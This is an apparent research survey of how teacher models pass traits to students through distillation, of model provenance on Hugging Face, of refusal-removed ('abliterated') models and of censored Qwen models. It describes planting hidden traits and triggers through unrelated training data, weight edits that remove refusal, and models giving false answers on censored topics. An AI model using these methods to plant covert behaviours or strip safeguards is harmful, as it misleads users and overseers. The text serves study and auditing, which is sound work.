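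A student can also pick up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Their teacher was an ordinary chat model given a hidden instruction, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time," and it continued number sequences 30,000 times. The researchers kept only the outputs that were correctly formatted numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of them. The student started from the same model as the teacher, without the instruction.

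Training on any numbers might change which animal a model names as its favourite, so a control student was trained on numbers the same model generated without the instruction. When the instruction was about Donald Trump, the Qwen2.5 7B student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier could barely distinguish the number sequences of a teacher instructed to love pandas from the control sequences (AUC 0.53).

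The effect seems to need a shared starting point. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core in a few steps. Teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. This also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts, by approximately $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how much each weight affects each output near $\theta_0$. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's:

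$$\delta \propto J^{\top} J \Delta$$

The dot product of the two movements shows whether the student follows the teacher:

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta \propto \Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's movement. If the unrelated outputs changed at all, the step goes partly in the same direction. If the teacher moved by taking a small step to reduce its loss on the trait, the student's step also reduces that loss, even though the student has seen no examples of the trait.

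Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher raises only the first, by 1. If the number outputs depend on the sum of the weights, the student matches them by raising both weights equally, so it gets part of the teacher's change but also changes the second weight, which the teacher didn't. If the outputs depend only on the second weight, the teacher's change doesn't affect them and the student learns nothing. A student with a different starting point already differs from the teacher in many unrelated ways, so matching the teacher's outputs may not move it towards the trait.

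The theorem covers only the first small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a full training run of a small image classifier with three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, where chance is about 10%. On 78% of training steps, its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. Removing that small component from the updates reduced accuracy to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

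### Steering vectors as an explanation

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the change inside a language model, which the theorem doesn't describe, is mostly a single vector added to the activations, called a steering vector. They computed the average change that the hidden instruction caused in the teacher's activations, and the average change that fine-tuning caused in the student's. The two vectors became closely aligned during training, while a control student's cosine similarity with the teacher's vector stayed near 0.1.

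Interventions supported this. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers prevented almost all the transfer, even with the instruction in place. Adding the vector without the instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half the behaviour.

The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Qwen's students tended to learn a preference for those whose vectors best steered the original model (a correlation of 0.75). The explanation also fits why traits fail to transfer between different models. Steering OLMo 3 towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers of a Qwen teacher with the same trait, so the trait goes with different number patterns in the two models.

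Blank and colleagues found no transfer when training changed all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, or when it used plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser such as Adam. Developers often train all the weights, so subliminal learning may be less common in real distillation than in these experiments.

A single steering vector doesn't account for everything that transfers from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they could find reached 48.8%. In a simpler version, the student reached 44.1%, and a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever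 a prompt contained a female name. After training on that teacher's number sequences, a student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names.

### Uneven transfer and neighbouring traits

Van der Weijden and colleagues found strong transfer in Qwen, less in Gemma and almost none in Ministral 8B. Some traits shifted in the opposite direction. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely than the control to name those animals.

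In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five models on number sequences and worked solutions to maths problems. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the teacher's animal.

| Model | Trained on numbers | Trained on maths solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.2 | +1.1 |
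| Qwen2.5 3B | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +9.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.2 | +13.3 |

The control students' averages changed by less than one point. The other students' averages combine very different results for different animals, and several of the 95% intervals include zero. A trait could also rise and fall again during training, so a tester who checks only the final model could miss it.

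Students often learn something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much a teacher with trait $z$ raised the probability of every possible answer $z'$:

$$SL(z, z') = \text{average of } \log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(z')}{p_{\text{original}}(z')}$$

In 75.3% of 900 cases, the student's probability of some other answer rose by a larger factor than its probability of the teacher's own trait. The other answer was usually from the same group, such as a similar colour. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". A diffing method that reported "prefers green" would then be right about the student, but a grader with only the teacher's instruction would mark it wrong.

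### Planted traits in ordinary answers

Researchers deliberately gave all of these teachers their traits by prompting, fine-tuning or steering them. The students are therefore also planted models, though indirectly, and some distilled planted models are harder to interpret than directly trained ones. These students show that traits can transfer, but they don't show which traits real teachers pass on.

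*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) also used teachers that had been deliberately given a trait, but its method was otherwise closer to ordinary distillation. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3 32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies and the unmodified model answered the same science and maths questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, so the students learned from correct answers unrelated to safety. They then tested the students on scenarios in which a model managing an operation must choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

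| Version of the teacher | Teacher | Qwen2.5 7B student | Granite 4.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to accept harm | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Unmodified | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Trained to avoid harm | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

Granite, an IBM model, doesn't share a starting point with Qwen3, so the theorem can't explain its result. Worked answers contain far more meaningful language than number sequences do, and perhaps some of their wording has similar associations in both models. Tang and Yen found that the other trained teacher would have continued differently at about 2% of the tokens. When they left those tokens out of training, the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers' students was 64% smaller for Granite and 28% smaller for Qwen than when they left out random tokens.

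The transfer didn't occur in every case. When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed, and the students' willingness to answer harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers'.

One of Tang and Yen's results doesn't depend on a planted trait. They had ordinary released models paraphrase the unmodified teacher's answers, then trained students on the paraphrases. Compared with the untrained model, the Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 14.5 points less often when Ministral 8B had paraphrased the answers, and 18.6 points more often when Granite had. The two sets of training questions differed somewhat, because the researchers dropped questions whose paraphrased answers were no longer correct, but the 33-point gap is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with several seeds.

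### Censorship in the DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is a documented teacher, though DeepSeek didn't build it to test alignment or interpretability methods. DeepSeek used R1 to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen students learned from about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek curated with R1.

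R1 is unusually distinctive in that it often skips its reasoning on topics that are politically sensitive in China and gives either a stock statement of the government's position or a refusal. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored in this way and that three other models had not flagged as harmful. R1 censored all of these prompts by construction, but in a fresh set of questions it also censored every answer on 66 of 96 topics. The six students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts.

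An answer key based on the teacher's best-known trait would therefore be almost entirely wrong for the students. The most likely reason is that the training samples contained few censored answers. Censorship transfers easily when the training text includes examples of it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan, and the model then gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan.

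The few remaining censored answers are harder to attribute without the same measurements for the Qwen and Llama starting models. In one, a student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 before refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square. That points to DeepSeek's text as the source, since the starting models are older than R1 and could not have learned its name.

Other studies give a different impression. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports refusals on such topics from a model it calls DeepSeek-R1-70B, which is probably the largest Llama student. It used prompts designed to bring out forbidden topics, so it can show that refusals exist but not how common they are. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that found much more censorship in the Qwen students than its own audit found in R1. The studies used different prompts and criteria, so a tester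 should measure teacher and students in the same way before deciding what passed from one to the other.

### Style, bias and the text as a separate suspect

Reasoning style gives a clearer result. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counted how often models backtracked, meaning they abandoned a line of reasoning and tried another. The student was Qwen3 8B, trained on 40,000 chemistry solutions written by Kimi K3.

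| Source of the reasoning | Solutions with any backtracking | Backtracking per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's training text | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student | 12.6% | 0.27 |

The student clearly took its style from the solutions it was trained on. But Kimi K3 had seen the correct product of each reaction when it wrote those solutions, and the researchers had told it to keep its reasoning concise and structured. Either could explain why it rarely backtracked. The trait may therefore come from how the researchers collected the data rather than from Kimi K3, which might backtrack often when solving the same problems unaided.

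Sometimes the starting model already has the trait in a weaker form. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced individual sentences in the output of R1 students and found that their starting models already checked and questioned their own reasoning, and that distillation made them do it more.

For values and biases, the choice of baseline matters. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models produced stereotypes in response to 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for instruction-tuned models, and suggests that distillation can transfer or amplify a teacher's biases. But the instruction-tuned models' post-training may have reduced stereotyping, so a student that started from the base model could score worse simply because it never had that training. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) explains that researchers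 still choose instruction-tuned baselines because learning to reason is hard to separate from learning to chat when a student is compared with a raw base model.

OLMo's post-training data come from many teachers instead of one. Removing four of the 20 models' responses from OLMo 2's preference data greatly reduced OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests, which is evidence about those four models as a group. Preference training also differs from imitation, because a model that learns from the contrast between two teachers could end up with more of a trait than either teacher has.

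### Comparing four models

To credit a trait to a particular teacher, a tester needs to measure it in four models: the student, its teacher, the starting model, and a second student that learned from another teacher's answers to the same prompts. If $y$ is the score for the trait, the student's change splits into two parts:

$$y_{\text{student A}} - y_{\text{start}} = (y_{\text{student B}} - y_{\text{start}}) + (y_{\text{student A}} - y_{\text{student B}})$$

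Comparing student B with the starting model shows how training on these prompts changed the model when another teacher wrote the answers, and comparing the two students shows which changes depended on the teacher.

A student can become more like its teacher without having inherited the teacher's behaviour. Suppose a starting model refuses 40% of borderline requests, teacher A refuses 10%, and A's student refuses 20%. Teacher B refuses 60%, and B's student, trained from the same starting model, refuses 22%. Both students refuse much less than the starting model although their teachers differ greatly, so most of the change must come from something other than the teacher. For example, if the training prompts were all maths problems, the answers contained no refusals, and training on them may have made the students refuse less. If B's student had refused 50% instead, the students would differ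 by 30 points in the same direction as their teachers, and the drop in A's student could be attributed to A.

This comparison works only if the two teachers differ on the trait, because a trait they share will appear in both students. The tester should filter both sets of answers in the same way, use the same training settings, and train several students from each teacher to measure how much the results vary with the seed. Even then, the result traces the trait only to the teacher's answers as collected, and the instructions used to collect them may have produced it. The tester should therefore also check whether the teacher shows the trait without those instructions.

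The second student is especially important because teacher and student may have learned the same thing from the same web pages. Suppose both models' pretraining data included a popular misquotation. The student's base model might not give it when asked, because it hasn't learned to answer questions reliably. After distillation, the student gives the misquotation, as its teacher does, so it appears to have inherited the error. But a student of a teacher that gives the correct wording would make the same mistake, as long as the training answers never mention the quotation.

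Searching the student's training text for the misquotation helps, but not finding it doesn't rule out the teacher as the source if the two models share a starting point, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait that the text never mentions. Using two versions of one teacher, as Tang and Yen did, is a stronger control. Both versions have the same pretraining, so a consistent difference between their students can't come from web pages that were in both the teacher's and the student's training data. For R1, the second version could be R1-1776, which Perplexity made by training R1 further to remove its censorship. A tester would have both models answer the same new prompts, then train a separate copy of one Qwen base model on each model's answers.

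## Public fine-tunes with incomplete records

R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version of R1, is one of a huge number of models made by changing someone else's published weights. The main place to find them is Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. Many are fine-tunes, while others are merges, which combine the weights of several models, or direct edits to the weights. Together they offer far more training differences than the open suites do, but their records are much less complete.

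### What the hub records

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) reports 3,265,679 models on the hub on 23 November 2026. A model's maker can name its parent and training datasets in its metadata, and describe the model in a documentation page called a model card. The parent field is optional, and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*).

Several studies counted how often makers provide this information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) cover the whole hub as of 2025. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers only models with more than 100 downloads.

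| Models | What the maker provides | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 million, whole hub | A named parent | 29.6% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| 1.92 million, whole hub | A named training dataset | 7.1% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| 1.86 million, whole hub | A model card | 67.0% | Laufer and colleagues |
| 97,940 with over 100 downloads | A named dataset | 39.4% | Erfan and colleagues |

The 29.6% figure understates how often makers of derived models name a parent, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to name. The gap between 7.1% and 39.4% suggests that the models people use are much better documented than the rest, although the two studies used different dates and tools.

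Derived models also tend to be less well documented than their parent models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated. Even when a card names the training dataset, the name doesn't show how much of the data the maker used or with what settings.

The parent named on a model card can also be wrong or too distant to be useful. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimates, from a manual reading of 500 cards, that fewer than half of the cards with any ancestry information name the actual parent. Many name only the original model at the root of the family.

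Ritch used model weights to check the named parents of 101 models. Two models looked unrelated to their named parents, and several others were closer to a different model. In one project, eight models listed the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B as their parent. Their weights differed from the chat version's by about 9.5%, but from the base model's by only 0.09%. The chat version differs from the base model by 9.4%. A tester who trusted the label would therefore conclude that the eight models' fine-tuning had removed all of Alibaba's post-training. Ritch did not choose the 101 models at random, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the hub.

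### Checking a parent from the weights

Two models trained from separate random starting weights should have no more in common than chance would produce. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so researchers can shuffle them to make copies of a model that were just as likely to come out of training. They then check whether the original pair is more similar than pairs made with the copies:

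$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies at least as similar as the original}}{1 + \text{number of copies}}$$

If none of 99 copies is as similar as the original, $p$ is 0.01. The tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models. But a low $p$ doesn't show which model came first, and two fine-tunes of the same parent would also produce a low $p$.

A tool has to compare several candidates to find the parent. Bin Adil and Aamir sample 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compare them with stored samples from known models. Their tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models tested, and reported none of 107 unrelated pairs as related. With so few pairs, the actual false-positive rate could still be almost 3%. The 107 pairs also exclude wrong parents from the right family, and choosing one of those is the mistake that matters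 most in cases like the Qwen one.

The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. If a merge is a weighted average of its parents, so is any sample of its weights:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $y$ is the sample from the merge, $x_i$ is the sample from parent $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that parent's share. For a merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of possible parents, and the shares it recovers can be misleading if the list omits an actual parent.

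A tester can also compare models' outputs. Ritch used 117 models with documented ancestry to test a weight-based measure against PhyloLM, which compares how models continue the same prompts. The first two rows of the table show how many of 83 parent–child pairs each method found when it was allowed to link 1% of the unrelated pairs by mistake.

| Test | From weights | From outputs |
|---|---|---|
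| Pairs found, unrelated models from other developers only | 98.8% | 66.3% |
| Pairs found, unrelated models from the same developer included | 94.0% | 61.5% |
| Whole families correctly grouped in a tree | 40 of 49 | 19 of 49 |

A 1% error rate is high for a search of the whole hub, because 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false parents. Checking one named parent is much less likely to produce a false match. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the precision of an output-based test rose to about 100% when the tester had a suspected parent, though the test found no more of the true pairs. Even an unreliable label on the hub is therefore useful as a hypothesis to test.

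Weight-based tests can't detect distillation, because a student doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. They can also miss a shared origin after long training. The two 410-million-parameter Pythia models, one trained with near-duplicate documents and the other without, started from the same weights. By the end of training, they scored 1.55 on Ritch's measure, where 0 means identical and about 1.57 means unrelated.

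The answer keys for these tests also have problems. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the hub's parent field as ground truth, although checking that field is one of the main uses for such a method. Bin Adil and Aamir avoided this problem by using only parents that the developers' documentation confirms.

### Abliterated models

An abliterated model is one whose maker has edited the weights to remove refusal. Such models seem well suited to testing because the maker usually names the parent model and states the intended effect. But the model cards don't list the side effects, so a tester has to measure them.

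*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model, both edited by the same maker, with the originals. Each model read analysts' briefings on 60 Polish companies, predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next week, stated its confidence, and wrote a sentence criticizing its decision. Five samples per company for each of 18 weeks gave 5,400 decisions per model. The originals never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

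| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Before running the experiment, Fafuła predicted that the edited models would be more optimistic, give fewer low-confidence answers and use fewer words of doubt. Only the first prediction passed its planned test. Almost no answers from any model fell below the planned cut-off for low confidence, and Fafuła settled the list of doubt words only after the run. All the results come from one task in one language, so they don't show whether the edited models are more positive in general or only in this role. The edited Qwen model followed instructions as well as the original, so a failure to follow instructions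 doesn't explain the results.

Other side effects of removing refusal also depend on the parent model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing refusal made five models better at noticing when researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. Each model's largest improvement in the gap between correct detections and false alarms was between 14.6 points (OLMo 3.1 32B) and 58.2 points (Gemma 3 27B). A random edit of the same size mostly brought no improvement. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), ordinary models still wrote coherently after refusal was removed, but models first trained to give longer refusals did not.

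The cause of these side effects isn't certain. Fafuła notes that the maker's exact procedure isn't public. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses other models from this maker and describes them as having had some fine-tuning after the original modification to repair damage. Either the modification or the fine-tuning could produce a side effect.

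Files other than the weights can also differ. The edited Gemma's instructions were garbled by an outdated chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model. Fafuła noticed this by comparing token counts, discarded the results and reran the model with the original's template. An earlier pilot, which compared two models compressed with different software, had suggested that the edit removed low-confidence answers. In the clean comparison, which used a higher cut-off for low confidence than planned, the edited Gemma gave such answers 30% of the time, compared with 16% for the original.

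### Why hub models make poor experiments

Developers choose which fine-tuned models to upload. Suppose someone fine-tunes ten copies of a model on the same data and publishes only the one with the best benchmark score, leaving no record of the other nine on the hub. The best of ten runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the published model will score about 3 points higher than the average run.

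Most developers of public fine-tunes release only one training run, so a tester can't separate the effect of the data from variation between random seeds. A single upload also often combines several changes, such as new training data, a merge with another model, and compression to a smaller file.

Choosing popular models introduces another bias without solving these problems. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads, so a sample of popular models is poor evidence about the rest. Some downloads don't reflect use, because automated software keeps fetching old models. Popular models may also lack open training data. The share of downloads going to models with it available fell from 79.3% in 2022 and earlier to about 39% in 2025.

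### Using siblings and repeated changes

The size of the hub partly makes up for this. One IBM Granite model had 146 recorded descendants when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. With many fine-tunes of one parent, a tester can subtract whatever fine-tuning usually does to that parent:

$$(y_i - y_{\text{parent}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - y_{\text{parent}}) = y_i - \bar{y}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of the fine-tune being studied, and $\bar{y}$ is the average score of $n$ others with the same parent. The parent's score cancels out. Suppose the parent refuses 60% of borderline requests, a medical fine-tune refuses 38%, and twenty other fine-tunes refuse 40% on average. Comparing the medical model only with its parent would suggest that medical data lowered refusals by 22 points, but the medical model refuses only 2 points less than the average of the other fine-tunes.

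The spread among siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, gives a cautious estimate of how large a difference must be to matter. This spread is usually wider than the variation from random seeds alone, because the siblings' training data also differ. Before using the siblings, the tester should check the weights to confirm that they share a parent.

Applying one change to several parent models helps show whether an effect comes from the change itself or depends on the model. Fafuła chose two models edited by the same maker for this reason. The edit made both more optimistic but moved their stated confidence in opposite directions, so a statement about how abliteration affects confidence would need to specify the parent. Two parents are still very few, because if the edit pushed a trait up or down at random in each model, both would move the same way half the time.

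### Censored models and public facts

Testers often know something about how a public fine-tune was trained but little about how the training changed its behavior. With Chinese models that censor political topics, they know more about the behavior than the training. Casademunt and colleagues used two Qwen3 models that often refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The training that produced this behavior is undocumented, but the facts about these subjects are public, so anyone can check whether an answer is true.

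To build the test, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics. They kept the 100 questions that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. GPT-4.1-mini then answered every question 20 times. A statement entered the answer key if it appeared in at least three of those answers and Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it. The key contains over 1,500 facts. Because the researchers chose questions that Qwen answered badly, the results don't show how often it gives false answers in general.

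The Qwen models sometimes answered correctly, and they gave many more of the facts after further training. The smaller model originally gave 26% of the facts across ten answers per question. After fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier, and ignorance can't explain all of its false answers.

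The test's results also differed from those on planted models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to keep secrets and tests ways of uncovering them. One technique that had worked well on planted models made both Qwen models less honest. Sparse autoencoders, which had also helped with planted models, revealed little that wasn't already in the text. Asking a Qwen model to judge its own answers, presented as another model's, detected falsehoods almost as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. This is direct evidence that a ranking of methods on planted models may not carry over to behaviour that arose in a developer's own training, though the models also differ in other ways.

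The answer key doesn't identify the source of the censorship, which could be pretraining text that repeats the government's account, example answers from another censored model, or preference data. If a method like the one in *Watch the Weights* attributed the censorship to one of these, a tester would have no training data to check the result against.

When training records are incomplete, further training on known data can identify part of the cause of a model's behavior. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, made the models' answers more truthful, while fine-tuning on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. The difference must come from the answers or from chance, and chance is a serious possibility because the researchers compared the datasets on only the ten tuning questions.
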